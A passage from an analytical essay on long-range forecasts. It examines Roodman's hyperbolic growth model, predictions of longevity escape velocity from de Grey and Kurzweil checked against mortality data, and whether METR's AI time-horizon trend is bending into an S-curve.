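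If we keep Roodman's exponent but start from the actual growth rate, the equation reaches infinity around 2069 instead of 2047. If we start from 2.5%, the rate at which he says a conventional forecast would have growth settle, it reaches infinity in the 2090s. These dates are no more reliable than his, since recent growth may have been unusually slow, and earlier slowdowns ended in bursts of innovation. But they show that his date is so early largely because the model assumes faster growth than the world has had.

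### Could AI restart the loop?

Roodman's best defence is that accelerating growth follows naturally from economic theory. In Robert Solow's standard model, growth is steady because the economist assumes that technology improves at a steady rate. Roodman instead let societies invest in technology as they do in everything else. Suppose an economy with one unit each of labour, capital, education and technology produces one unit of output. If investment doubles all four, output quadruples, because there are twice as many inputs and each is twice as productive. If the larger output then pays for enough investment to triple all four, output grows ninefold, to 36.

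That example increases the number of workers along with everything else, which stopped happening when families became smaller. How much this matters depends on how quickly ideas become harder to find. Roodman measures this with a number that is zero if a given investment always produces the same advance in technology, and negative if it produces less as technology improves. With illustrative values for the rest of his model, growth explodes as long as that number is above −9. American data from 1930 to 2015 suggest a value of about −3, well within that range.

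But if we hold the number of workers fixed and apply the same condition, the threshold rises from −9 to about −1.5. The American figure is then below it, so the model no longer gives an explosion. The theory supports a hyperbola only if extra output leads to extra people, but for more than a century richer societies have tended to have fewer children.

This view has a separate explanation for steady growth. If ideas keep getting harder to find, constant progress takes ever more researchers, and their number did grow in the twentieth century. Roodman objects that population growth in the United States fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s while output per person kept growing at much the same rate. But a growing share of people went into research, and American firms could also use ideas from abroad, so the number of people working on new ideas could rise much faster than the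 American population.

AI could restore the missing link between output and the number of researchers. Industrial machines replaced physical labor but not thinking, so a country that grew richer could buy more engines but could not quickly add more inventors. If AI systems can do research, including research on AI, then higher output can pay for more researchers, whose ideas raise output further. In Roodman's model, the threshold would move back to −9 if the number of workers grew with output.

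This is a good reason to think that growth could accelerate again, and it doesn't depend on anyone's estimate of output in 5000 BCE, but it doesn't support the date of 2047. Roodman's equation assumes the loop has always been working, so it can't be used to predict when AI will be good enough to restart it. A curve fitted to human history also can't be used to predict how fast the new loop would run, because people take about twenty years to raise and educate, while a company can copy a program as soon as it has the computers to run it. Growth could then be faster than the curve implies, or slower if the work that AI cannot do slows everything else down.

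## Why has radical life extension also been forecast as close?

Kurzweil expects medicine to overcome ageing within about ten years of machines reaching human level, and some leaders of AI companies now make similar claims. Most of these forecasts concern longevity escape velocity, the state in which medicine adds at least one year to remaining life expectancy for each year that passes. Reaching it would require treatments that keep improving fast enough, but not a complete cure for ageing. Accidents and violence would still kill some people.

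### De Grey's repair plan

In *Escape Velocity*, Aubrey de Grey (2004), a Cambridge computer scientist who had taught himself biology, compared ageing to jumping off a cliff. A weak jetpack only delays the landing, but one that gains power quickly enough lifts its wearer away from the ground. His plan, Strategies for Engineered Negligible Senescence (SENS), sorts the damage left by the body's normal chemistry into seven categories and proposes a way to repair or get around each. Other researchers were seeking drugs that mimic a very low-calorie diet, which lengthens the lives of mice, and they often predicted a 20% gain in human lifespan. De Grey thought even that was too high, because he expected the diet to give long-lived animals about the same number of extra years as short-lived ones.

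He did not expect the first repairs to work for long. In an excerpt from his 2007 book, which Edge published as *Bootstrapping Our Way to an Ageless Future*, he imagined treatments that remove only the "easy" half of the damage. A 60-year-old has 60 years' worth of both easy and difficult damage, and the treatment makes them biologically 20 years younger. By 80 the patient is biologically 60 again, but has 20 years of easy damage and 80 of difficult damage, so the same treatment makes them perhaps ten years younger, and the next round helps less. The patient survives only if researchers have learned to repair some of the difficult damage by then.

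People, unlike mice, have time to wait for better treatments. Tripling a two-year-old mouse's remaining lifespan gives researchers about two years to find one, while the first human treatments would give them twenty. De Grey estimated that researchers would need to halve the unrepairable damage every 40 years at first, and less often after that.

De Grey used the history of flight to argue that refinements to the first rejuvenation treatments would keep up. For centuries engineers misjudged how hard it would be to fly, but after the Wright brothers succeeded, progress was steady. Lindbergh crossed the Atlantic 24 years later, the first jet airliner followed after another 22 years, and Concorde after 20 more. De Grey concluded that breakthroughs are hard to date but refinements are fairly predictable. If so, nobody can say when the first rejuvenation treatment will arrive, and every date for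 escape velocity depends on that. His example also shows that refinement can stop, since Concorde last flew in 2003 and today's airliners are slower.

### The dates so far

| Made | Forecaster | Forecast | Due | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | Kurzweil | Life expectancy above 100 | 2019 | Missed |
| 1999 | Kurzweil | Life expectancy about 120 | 2029 | Open |
| June 2004 | De Grey | Remaining lifespan of mice trebled, if funded | 2014 | Missed, without the funding |
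| December 2004 | De Grey | Repair plan working in people | 2024 | Missed |
| 2011 | De Grey | Even odds of medical control of ageing | about 2036 | Open |
| 2018 | Kurzweil | Escape velocity | 2028–2030 | Moved later |
| about 2019 | De Grey | Even odds of escape velocity | about 2035 | Open |
| 2024 | Kurzweil | Escape velocity | 2029–2035 | Narrowed |
| 2025 and 2026 | Kurzweil | Escape velocity | about 2032 | Open |

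De Grey's forecast about mice depended on perhaps $100 million a year in funding, which he never had. In the same paper, he wrote that treatments for people would probably take at least 25 years and might take 100. Six months later, he told the BBC that the plan should be working in people within 20 years, according to The Kurzweil Library's *We will be able to live to 1,000* (2004). He also said the first person to live to 1,000 might already be 60, a forecast that nobody can confirm before 2944.

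He has since preferred to give probabilities. The Week's *Is it possible to live to 1,000* quotes his estimate of a 50-50 chance within about 25 years. At a conference some years later, he cut his estimate from 20 years to 18, according to Fight Aging!'s *Reporting on the Longevity Leaders Conference*. In an interview, *Aubrey de Grey on the Dawn of the Era of Human Rejuvenation*, he gave a 50% chance by around 2035. His predicted date therefore moved about twelve years later between 2004 and 2011 and has hardly changed since.

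Kurzweil's dates have moved less, apart from his early ones. According to Coast to Coast AM's *Human Life Expectancy*, his 1999 book forecast that lifespans would exceed 100 years by 2019 and reach around 120 by 2029. American life expectancy was about 79 in 2019. It would have to rise by about 40 years over the next three years for the second forecast to come true.

The later dates come from interviews and articles. doc.surf's *Longevity escape velocity*, an encyclopedia entry, gives his 2018 forecast of 10 to 12 years and his 2024 range of 2029 to 2035. ARPU quotes him telling the newspaper Nikkei "around 2032", and Business Today (2026) also reported 2032 last June. In November, however, 24 Канал's *Футуролог каже, що вже скоро тривалість життя зростатиме швидше, ніж ми старіємо* gave 2029.

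It may be hard to tell whether Kurzweil was right even in 2032. In a passage published by Fortune, he limits the forecast to "the most diligent and informed people", and national statistics don't record their deaths separately. He also expects humanity to reach escape velocity before anyone notices. He thinks AI-designed drugs will keep the diligent and informed alive until the 2030s, when tiny robots in their blood will adjust its levels of hormones, nutrients and oxygen and take over some of the work of failing organs.

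### How fast death rates would have to fall

An adult's risk of dying doubles about every eight years, a pattern known as the Gompertz law, so it grows by a factor of 2^(1/8), or about 1.09, each year. To hold a person's risk constant, medicine must reduce the death rate at every age by the same factor each year, which is a fall of 8.3%. De Grey's figure in 2004 was about 10%, because he assumed that risk rises slightly faster with age.

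The table follows a 60-year-old with a 1% chance of dying within a year. It assumes that death rates keep falling indefinitely, by the same percentage at every age.

| Annual fall in death rates | Risk at 60 | At 68 | At 76 | At 84 | Average years left at 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 2.0% | 4.0% | 8.0% | 22 |
| 1.5% | 1% | 1.8% | 3.1% | 5.6% | 25 |
| 4% | 1% | 1.4% | 2.1% | 3.0% | 31 |
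| 8.3% | 1% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 100 |

Getting about halfway to the threshold adds nine years of life, and getting the rest of the way adds another 69. This is why de Grey could claim that the first person to reach 1,000 would probably be only five to ten years younger than the first to reach 150. If the fall continued at 10% a year forever, the formula implies that more than half of all 60-year-olds would never die, which can't be right because repairing cells would not prevent every accident.

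Death rates have fallen much more slowly. Bonnet, Alliger and colleagues (2026), in *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity*, studied 450 regions of Western Europe from 1992 to 2019. Between the ages of 35 and 84, the chance of dying fell by 1.4% to 2.3% a year, depending on age and sex. At that pace, it halves every 30 to 50 years, whereas escape velocity requires it to halve every eight. For women aged 55 to 74, the fall slowed from 2.1% a year in the 1990s to 0.7% in the 2010s.

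Kurzweil describes the same gap in months. Business Today reports his estimate that scientific progress already gives people back about five months for each year they live, while 24 Канал puts the figure at four. By the Gompertz law, a 1.5% fall in death rates gives everyone the risk of a person about two months younger. The European figures therefore equal two to just over three months a year, and about one month for women aged 55 to 74 in the 2010s. Kurzweil's estimates would require death rates to fall by 2.8% to 3.5% a year, so even his estimate of current progress looks too high.

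### What has happened to life expectancy

The best evidence for optimism is a graph that the demographers James Oeppen and James Vaupel published in 2002. For each year since 1840, it shows women's life expectancy in the country where it was highest. That figure had risen by three months a year for 160 years and showed no sign of slowing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *We Can Live Far Longer, Study Says*. Populations had repeatedly passed the limits that experts set. In 1928 one expert put the maximum at just under 65, when women in New Zealand already had a higher life expectancy. On average, such limits lasted five years after publication, according to Our World in Data's *The rise of maximum life expectancy* (2020).

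The graph shows that the pessimists were wrong about ceilings, but it doesn't support a forecast of escape velocity. Its line is straight and rises by three months a year, a quarter of the pace required. Much of the rise also came from saving children, which raises life expectancy at birth but does nothing for someone who is already 60. In *Will life expectancy increase indefinitely by three months every year*, French demographers disputed even that the rise was steady, arguing that gains came faster during the fight against infectious disease than during the later one against heart disease.

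In 1990, S. Jay Olshansky, a public health researcher in Chicago, predicted that gains in life expectancy would slow, and called it "highly unlikely" that the average would exceed 85. In 2024 he and his colleagues checked that prediction against death rates from 1990 to 2019 in Hong Kong, the United States and the eight countries with the longest-lived populations. Gains had slowed in almost all of them, according to Scientific American's *Human Longevity May Have Reached its Upper Limit*. Even in Hong Kong, where people lived longest, only 12.8% of girls and 4.4% of boys born in 2019 were expected to reach 100.

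Olshansky told the magazine that the result was "a definitive yes" in support of his early work. The result does support what he said about a slowdown, but it only partly supports the limit. *Have We Maxed Out on Life Expectancy Gains* reports his team's calculation that raising men's life expectancy from 82 to 83 would require cutting death rates by 9.5%, and raising women's from 88 to 89 would require cutting them by 20.3%. Women in the longest-lived places have therefore already passed 85, although the average for both sexes is still close to it.

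These are period life expectancies, which estimate how long people would live on average if they faced one year's death rates throughout their lives. Cohort life expectancy is the average lifespan of the people born in a given year, who benefit from any later progress in medicine. It is the fairer measure for forecasts of long life, but nobody knows its final value until almost everyone in the group has died.

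Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas (2025), in *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains*, forecast the life expectancy of people born between 1939 and 2000 in 23 rich countries. Among people born from 1900 to 1938, life expectancy in the country where it was highest had risen by 0.46 years with each year of birth. If that had continued, people born in 1980 would live to 100 on average. Six forecasting methods instead gave gains of 0.22 to 0.29 years per year of birth, and none forecast an average of 100 for people born in any year studied. In Switzerland, which the researchers examined in detail, more than half of the slowdown came from children under five, whose death rate is now so low that reducing it further would add little to life expectancy.

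Some of these methods have underestimated life expectancy before, one of them by more than two years when Andrade and colleagues tested them on people born from 1919 to 1938. That error was still smaller than the shortfall the same method now predicts, and even when they doubled the predicted falls in mortality, gains remained slower than before. More hopefully, Bonnet and colleagues found that the regions with the highest life expectancy have continued to gain about two and a half months a year for men and one and a half for women, with no sign of a limit. But those gains are steady, and escape velocity requires them to become several times faster.

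### Treatments aimed at ageing itself

All of these studies describe a period when doctors treated diseases one at a time. De Grey said in *Have We Maxed Out on Life Expectancy Gains* that Olshansky's data were solid evidence that lifespans would not rise by more than another decade without fundamental breakthroughs against ageing. The paper's title called radical life extension implausible, and De Grey objected that the data gave no reason to think those breakthroughs would not come. William Mair, who studies ageing at Harvard, made a similar point in Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Life expectancy may be reaching upper limits* (2024). Nobody had tried to slow ageing across a population between 1990 and 2019, so the record cannot show whether it would work.

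Olshansky largely agrees and has written that the limits are "not brick walls", but he disagrees about the odds. In 2000 he bet against the biologist Steven Austad, who said the first person to live to 150 had already been born. Both accepted that this would require a breakthrough in treating ageing, probably by the middle of the century, and Austad said the 2024 paper changed nothing about their bet. Olshansky can't win before 2150, when the last people born in 2000 would turn 150.

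The reply is sound, but if past gains are no guide to treatments for ageing, optimists can't use them to predict when those treatments will arrive either. Forecasters then have to rely on results from laboratories and clinics.

*By 2032, we will defeat aging* (Gefen, 2026) describes drugs aimed at mechanisms of ageing and attempts to rejuvenate adult cells by partial reprogramming, which returns them some of the way to a youthful state. Most of this work is still in cells, animals or preliminary human studies, and much of it targets particular diseases of old age. Eating less makes worms, flies and mice live longer and delays their diseases, but Mair says it is too soon to know whether it does the same for people.

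Medicine has advanced faster against single diseases. *Why we've already cured ageing (if you're under 50)* (Steele, 2026) lists a gene-editing treatment that sharply lowers cholesterol, a cancer vaccine tailored to each patient's tumour, and a trial in which 10 of 12 people with type 1 diabetes no longer needed insulin injections after receiving laboratory-grown cells. However, an 80-year-old saved from a heart attack still has an 80-year-old's risk of cancer and dementia, which is why Olshansky compares treating the diseases of old age to Whac-A-Mole.

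Steele's case for optimism is that treatments don't have to arrive together. A child born in the 1950s might have escaped polio through a vaccine, a heart attack through statins, and later cancer through a drug developed in the 2020s. Each treatment only had to come before the disease it prevented. Life expectancy has risen this way so far, and the same process is compatible with a rise of two or three months a year.

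### Could AI compress the schedule?

Steele quotes two forecasts. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, predicts that AI will fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten years. Demis Hassabis, who shared a Nobel prize for AlphaFold, a program that predicts protein structures, has said that the end of disease may be within reach in the next decade or so.

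Amodei's figures imply that progress would be ten times as fast. If death rates had been falling by 1.5% a year, they would then fall by about 14% a year, well above the 8.3% needed for escape velocity. A sixfold acceleration would be enough. But death rates would have to keep falling that fast indefinitely, and Amodei's claim covers a decade at most. A century of progress at the recent rate would reduce death rates by 78%, equivalent to making everyone about 17 years younger. That would be an extraordinary gain for one decade, but people would then go on ageing as before unless the progress included a treatment for ageing itself.

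Kurzweil argues that biology is turning into a branch of computing. In the Freethink article *Ray Kurzweil explains how AI makes radical life extension possible*, he blames slow progress on researchers' dependence on luck and laborious laboratory screening. He says AI could simulate an enormous number of possible drugs, so medical discovery would speed up along with computers.

A thousandfold error in Kurzweil's estimate of the brain's computing power moves his date for human-level AI by only about 13 years, because computing power keeps doubling. A similar logarithmic relationship weakens his forecast for lifespans, because each halving of death rates at every age adds only about eight years of life. A thousandfold reduction would add about 80 years. An exponential improvement in medicine therefore produces a straight line in life expectancy, much like the one Oeppen and Vaupel drew.

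Faster computers also can't supply the facts a simulation needs. Engineers know how a chip works because they designed it, but de Grey wrote that scientists were still "profoundly ignorant" of how even a mouse's body works in detail. AI can sometimes make up for such gaps by learning from examples. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins without a complete theory of how they fold, but it learned from a public collection of structures that laboratories had spent about half a century measuring. No comparable collection exists for the twenty-year effects of rejuvenation treatments on people, because nobody has received such a treatment for that long.

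Trials in people are slow for a related reason. Suppose a drug stopped ageing, and researchers gave it to 1,000 people aged 60 and a placebo to 1,000 others of the same age. By the Gompertz law, with a starting risk of death of 1% a year, about 30 treated people and 34 on the placebo would die within three years, a difference that could easily be due to chance. After ten years the figures would be 95 and 147. Fight Aging!'s *Optimism on the Timeline for Extending Human Lifespans by 20 Years* likewise expects it to take ten to twenty years to learn how a combination of treatments affects human lifespan.

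The objection is weaker against treatments that reverse ageing. If a treatment gave 60-year-olds the death rates of 40-year-olds, only about six of the 1,000 would die within three years, so a trial could detect the effect in less than a decade. Researchers can also estimate a person's biological age from measurements of the body, which might shorten trials of slower-acting drugs. They would first have to show that drugs that lower this estimate also prevent deaths.

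Long trials delay the first benefits but don't necessarily limit how fast later ones arrive. If every treatment takes ten years to test, but AI supplies ten times as many good candidates and there are enough doctors and volunteers to test them all at once, ten times as many treatments will reach patients each year after a ten-year wait. A forecast of 2032 can't come true with that delay unless the decisive treatments are already in trials. The delay matters much less to a typical 40-year-old in a rich country, who can expect to live about another 40 years by Steele's figures.

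## Can data show where a growth curve will bend?

The hope that AI will speed up medicine depends, like most of the other forecasts, on AI continuing to improve at roughly its recent pace. No exponential growth can continue forever in a finite world, but forecasters cannot tell from the data when this curve will bend, and they may not be able to detect the bend for some months after it happens.

### How little separates the curves

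Take an S-curve with a ceiling *K*, and let *n* be the number of doubling times since its inflection point, counted at the curve's early pace and negative before the inflection. The curve is

*S* = *K*/(1 + 2^(−*n*)).

Long before the inflection point, 2^(−*n*) is so large that the 1 hardly matters, and *S* is almost exactly the exponential *K* × 2^*n*. Dividing that exponential by the S-curve gives 1 + 2^*n*. At the inflection point, *n* is zero and the ratio is 2, so the S-curve is only one doubling behind the exponential. The table uses a doubling time of four months and a ceiling of 100.

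| Months from inflection | Exponential | S-curve | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| −12 | 12.5 | 11.1 | 1.1 |
| −8 | 25 | 20 | 1.25 |
| −4 | 50 | 33 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 100 | 50 | 2 |
| 4 | 200 | 67 | 3 |
| 8 | 400 | 80 | 5 |
| 12 | 800 | 89 | 9 |

If each measurement could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, the gap between the exponential and the S-curve at the inflection point is no larger than the possible error in one measurement. The S-curve's percentage growth rate has halved by then, but that is also hard to see. In the four months before the inflection point, the exponential doubles and the S-curve grows by half, and one unusually good or bad model could hide that difference. Refitting the exponential whenever a new model comes out hides more of the gap, because a slightly lower growth rate brings the line closer to the latest points.

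The bend in a growth curve is obvious a year later. It is hard to detect in roughly the year around the inflection point, when a warning would be most useful.

### METR's time horizons

The best-known growth curve in AI comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It tracks the time horizon, which is how long a human expert takes to do tasks that an AI model completes with a 50% success rate. Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR introduced the measure in March 2025, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. The time horizon has no upper limit, unlike most test scores, which are percentages and flatten near 100 even if the models keep improving.

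The first version used 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Some took people seconds and others a working day. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. Skilled contractors attempt most of the tasks against the clock, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of each task. An AI model then attempts every task several times, and METR fits its success rate, *p*, to the formula

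*p* = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*).

Here *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the model's time horizon, and *β* sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the model succeeds half the time. This curve is also S-shaped, but it plots success against task length rather than time, so its shape doesn't show whether progress will slow.

METR then plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line. From 2019 to early 2025, the horizon doubled about every seven months. Kwa and colleagues predicted that within five years AI systems would be able to automate many software tasks that take people a month.

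A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and AI agents usually finish them several times faster. The model's chance of success is about even across two-hour tasks as a whole, but it varies from task to task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always completed about a third, always failed another third and had mixed results on the rest. The contractors also came to each task without background knowledge, so their times are closer to a new employee's than to those of someone who knows the project.

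In January 2026 METR enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* gives these doubling times, in days:

| Models released | Original tasks | Revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 | 196 |
| Since 2023 | 165 | 131 |
| Since 2024 | 109 | 89 |

The figures in the first row match partly because METR reused its old estimates for the earliest models. The other rows differ mostly because of the choice of tasks. On the revised suite, the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, which made the line between them steeper.

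The horizons are much less certain than the smooth line makes them look. METR had timed people successfully on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimated the length of the others. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the choice of tasks alone often makes a horizon uncertain by a factor of two in either direction. Leaving out the publicly available tasks cut the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to about seven. Because all the models attempt the same tasks, some of this error affects them alike, so comparisons between models are more reliable than the estimates for each model.

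The time-horizon scale may also be uneven. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems without assuming that a task's difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time people need. Difficulty hardly rose between two-minute and thirty-minute tasks. Going from a three-minute horizon to a thirty-minute one is therefore much easier than going from thirty minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The leading models crossed this easy stretch between 2023 (GPT-4) and early 2025 (Claude 3.7 Sonnet), so some of the rapid growth in those years may reflect the scale. Likewise, a future bend in the graph could come from a hard stretch of tasks rather than slower progress in AI.

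### An S-curve fitted to the same data

METR considered an S-curve in 2025 and rejected it, reporting that the inflection point would be far in the future. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted one to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. Their curve had its inflection point on 6 June 2025, eight months before they published.

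Two teams could get such different answers from nearly the same data because the early part of an S-curve contains almost no information about its ceiling. If the ceiling is five times the present value, the S-curve is now 20% below the exponential that matched its start. If the ceiling is a hundred times the present value, it is 1% below. A forecaster would have to know the present value to well within 20% to tell these ceilings apart, and METR's estimates are far less precise than that. METR does not use such fits, partly because small differences in the data can produce "wildly different asymptotes". It also says it has seen no sign of a slowdown, but this is a weaker reason because there would be little sign of one until the bend had passed.

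Ge and colleagues did not rely only on the single curve. They also proposed that two technologies had driven progress. One was the base model, which improved as companies used more data and larger networks. The other was reasoning, meaning training a model to work through a problem in writing before it answers, which OpenAI introduced with o1-preview in September 2024. Their formula multiplies the two:

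horizon = *γ*₁ × base × (1 + *γ*₂ × reasoning).

The constants *γ*₁ and *γ*₂ set the size of each contribution, and the reasoning term is zero for models without that training. Ge and colleagues tried three shapes for the components: S-curves, exponentials, and splines, which are flexible curves made of joined polynomials. With S-curves, the base component reached its inflection point on 21 November 2024, and the reasoning component was projected to reach its own on 6 June 2026. In the S-curve version, reasoning training was introduced just as the gains from larger models were fading, and it kept the total rising. Progress would soon level off without another breakthrough of similar size.

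The paper compares the fits by mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between fitted and measured horizons. The last column shows the square root of this value, which gives a typical error in minutes.

| Fit | Mean squared error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Single S-curve | 27.37 | 5 |
| Two components, S-curves | 203.69 | 14 |
| METR's exponential | 339.93 | 18 |
| Two components, splines | 511.80 | 23 |
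| Two components, exponentials | 2,874.67 | 54 |

Ge and colleagues also proved a theorem about multiplying S-curves. Take *k* of them, each with a ceiling of 1, and space their inflection points evenly at times *α*, 2*α* and so on up to *kα*, with *α* at least 2. Before time zero, the product grows exponentially, in proportion to e^(*kx*), where *x* is time. After the last inflection point, it stays between a quarter and 1. In between, it is roughly

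exp(−(*α*/2)(*k* − *x*/*α*)²).

The percentage growth rate of a product is the sum of the rates of its factors. Each S-curve contributes a rate of about 1 before its inflection point and almost nothing well after it. With three factors, the total rate is about 3 at first, then 2, then 1, then close to zero. The product can therefore keep growing fast while one technology after another levels off, and it flattens only when the last one does.

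But each bend slows the growth, so the doubling time should get longer, and METR's doubling times had got shorter. The theorem's evenly spaced case therefore does not describe these data. The fitted model can, because it lets reasoning start late and improve faster than the base model did.

### Why the newest models decided the fit

The single S-curve did best in the table partly because Ge and colleagues minimised error in minutes, whereas METR minimises it in logarithms. In Ge and colleagues' data, GPT-5.1 Codex Max had a horizon of 173 minutes and the first GPT-4 had one of about 5.4 minutes. A curve that is 20% too high for the newer model misses by 35 minutes, a squared error of about 1,200. A curve that gives GPT-4 twice its measured horizon misses by only 5.4 minutes, a squared error of 29. The 20% error therefore counts 41 times as much as the 100% error. In logarithms, the 100% error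 counts about 14 times as much as the 20% error.

Minimising error in minutes therefore fits the curve mainly to the models released since late 2024 and gives almost no weight to the years when horizons rose from seconds to minutes. The recent horizons were close to a straight line, as is the middle of an S-curve. Neither way of measuring error is wrong in general, but measuring it in logarithms suits these data better because METR's uncertainty is proportional to the horizon. A factor of two is a few minutes for GPT-4 and several hours for a recent model.

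Ge and colleagues acknowledged most of this. They called the comparison of errors "not fair" because they had fitted the models in different ways. They tested every curve on the data used to fit it, and their two-component model had more parameters than METR's line. They had assumed that the components multiply and had left out other sources of progress. They still considered continued exponential growth plausible and wanted later data to show which forecast was more accurate.

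### What later models did

On METR's original suite, OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, had a horizon of 94 minutes, and GPT-5, from August, had a horizon of 138 minutes. The horizon at the June inflection point was presumably between the two, so the single S-curve implied a ceiling of twice that value, or about 3 to 4.5 hours.

In December 2025, before the paper came out, METR had already published a figure above the ceiling. It gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 289 minutes, almost five hours, but the interval ran from under two hours to 21 hours, so the ceiling could still have been right. A measurement from March 2026 ruled it out. METR put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, all of it well above the ceiling. The revised tasks cannot account for the difference, because they had raised the horizons of recent models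 by at most 55%, and raising the ceiling by that much would bring it to only about seven hours.

The two-component model lasted a little longer, because its forecasts stayed close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026. Doubling every seven months from the newest horizon in the paper's data gives about four hours in March 2026 and six in July, so both curves were below Mythos Preview's horizon. The model's ceiling is somewhere near 12 hours, because the reasoning component could at most double the total after its inflection point in June and the base component had little left to add.

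By then METR's tasks were becoming too easy to measure the best models. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even the enlarged suite as nearly saturated, and in May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. When the best models fail few of the tasks, a few results can move the estimate by hours, so a slowdown or speed-up would be hard to see.

METR therefore added much longer tasks for its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the best models could now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, or 40 hours, and that the horizon was doubling every 3.6 months, which is a tenfold increase each year. Forty hours is about nine times the highest ceiling under the single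 S-curve and more than three times the highest under the two-component model.

The new figure is not strictly comparable with the old ones, because the tasks are different and most of the human times are estimates. But the error would have to be very large for either ceiling to be right. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (2026), a blogger writing as ErnestScribbler recalculated METR's results, allowing for uncertainty in the human times. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

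The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. An error that doubled every human time would double every model's horizon and leave the slope of the line unchanged. Only an error that grows or shrinks with the length of the task can change the slope. METR may have introduced such an error by giving the harder tasks to more skilled people, but ErnestScribbler could not test this. Those people would have finished sooner than a typical expert, making the hard tasks look too short and recent progress too slow. Errors in the estimated lengths could have the opposite effect, since the tasks that look longest are often those with overestimated lengths.

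METR's original line did not forecast these results well either. Doubling every seven months from 173 minutes would give nine and a half hours after a year, about a quarter of what METR found. The horizons grew faster than both the exponential and the S-curve predicted, and a METR researcher revised a month-old forecast upwards in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found a similar acceleration in several other measures, at about the time reasoning models appeared in 2024. Ge and colleagues were therefore probably right that reasoning had changed the curve, but they could not tell from 15 data points how far the change would go.

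A forecast based on causes can do better than one based only on the shape of the curve. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the January revision, predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable part of AI companies' spending on computing. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, and companies use it to teach reasoning. A company that uses 1% of its computing for this training can increase it fiftyfold without buying more chips, whereas one that already uses half can only double it. Someone who knew the companies' budgets could check how close they were to that limit. The slowdown had not appeared by November 2026, when growth was still about tenfold a year, but the forecast extends through 2027.

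The curve could still be bending now. Suppose the 40-hour horizon of November 2026 were exactly at the inflection point of an S-curve, with a ceiling of 80 hours. Extending the earlier trend from 40 hours would give 80 hours in March 2027 and 160 by late June, while the S-curve would give 53 and 64. The March gap is within METR's usual margin of error, so an observer would probably have to wait until the summer to be sure.

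### Tasks that nobody can check automatically

METR's graph mostly measures work that a program can mark as right or wrong. Reinforcement learning works best on the same kind of task, because it needs a reliable signal of success. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks whose answers are harder to verify. If so, a forecaster who predicts the graph correctly could still be badly wrong about AI's progress in most jobs.

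The November update included some tasks that require judgment. In one, AI models designed new tests of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that none of the designs was good enough for METR to use, and that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But the models were improving. On test design, METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" and models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar".

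Those grades show progress but not its rate. A horizon that goes from four hours to 40 has grown tenfold, but the distance between "clearly below" and "borderline above" has no unit, so nobody can calculate a doubling time from the grades. METR also had only a few such tasks. Matt Putz, one of the researchers, told MIT Technology Review that judgment-laden tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify". Researchers therefore don't yet have a growth curve for this kind of work that they could check for a bend.

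Companies' own records show a similar gap. OpenAI reported in November that its models did worse on the tasks its employees gave them than on METR's original suite. Ramez Naam, the technologist who doubted that AI could keep designing better versions of itself, used internal data published by OpenAI and Google DeepMind to estimate their models' horizons for real work at 80% reliability. According to Faisal, Naam's estimates were nine minutes for Google's models and, after an adjustment, 16 minutes for OpenAI's. The horizons extrapolated from METR's graph were about five and 11 hours, or 33 and 41 times as long.

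Some of that difference may come from what people choose to delegate. As models improve, employees give them harder and vaguer work, so success rates can stay low while ability rises. METR gives every model the same tasks, which makes them better for measuring change, but these tasks leave out the unclear instructions and unwritten knowledge that make ordinary work hard. In earlier experiments, METR found that AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result instead of running automatic tests.

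The gap matters most for forecasts in which AI takes over AI research. Writing and debugging the code for an experiment is largely checkable work, but choosing which experiment to run is not, and the results of that choice may take months to judge. A time horizon of a week on checkable tasks is therefore weak evidence of how well AI can choose experiments. METR examined the pace of research separately in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

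## Have AI forecasts since 2020 been too early or too late?

Since 2020, forecasters have made many predictions about AI that give a test score or a sum of money and a date only a few years away, so we can now check many of them. Forecasters mostly underestimated growth in test scores and revenue, while company leaders' dates for machines smarter than any person have tended to be too early. We can't yet check the survey dates for human-level AI, but they have moved a long way.

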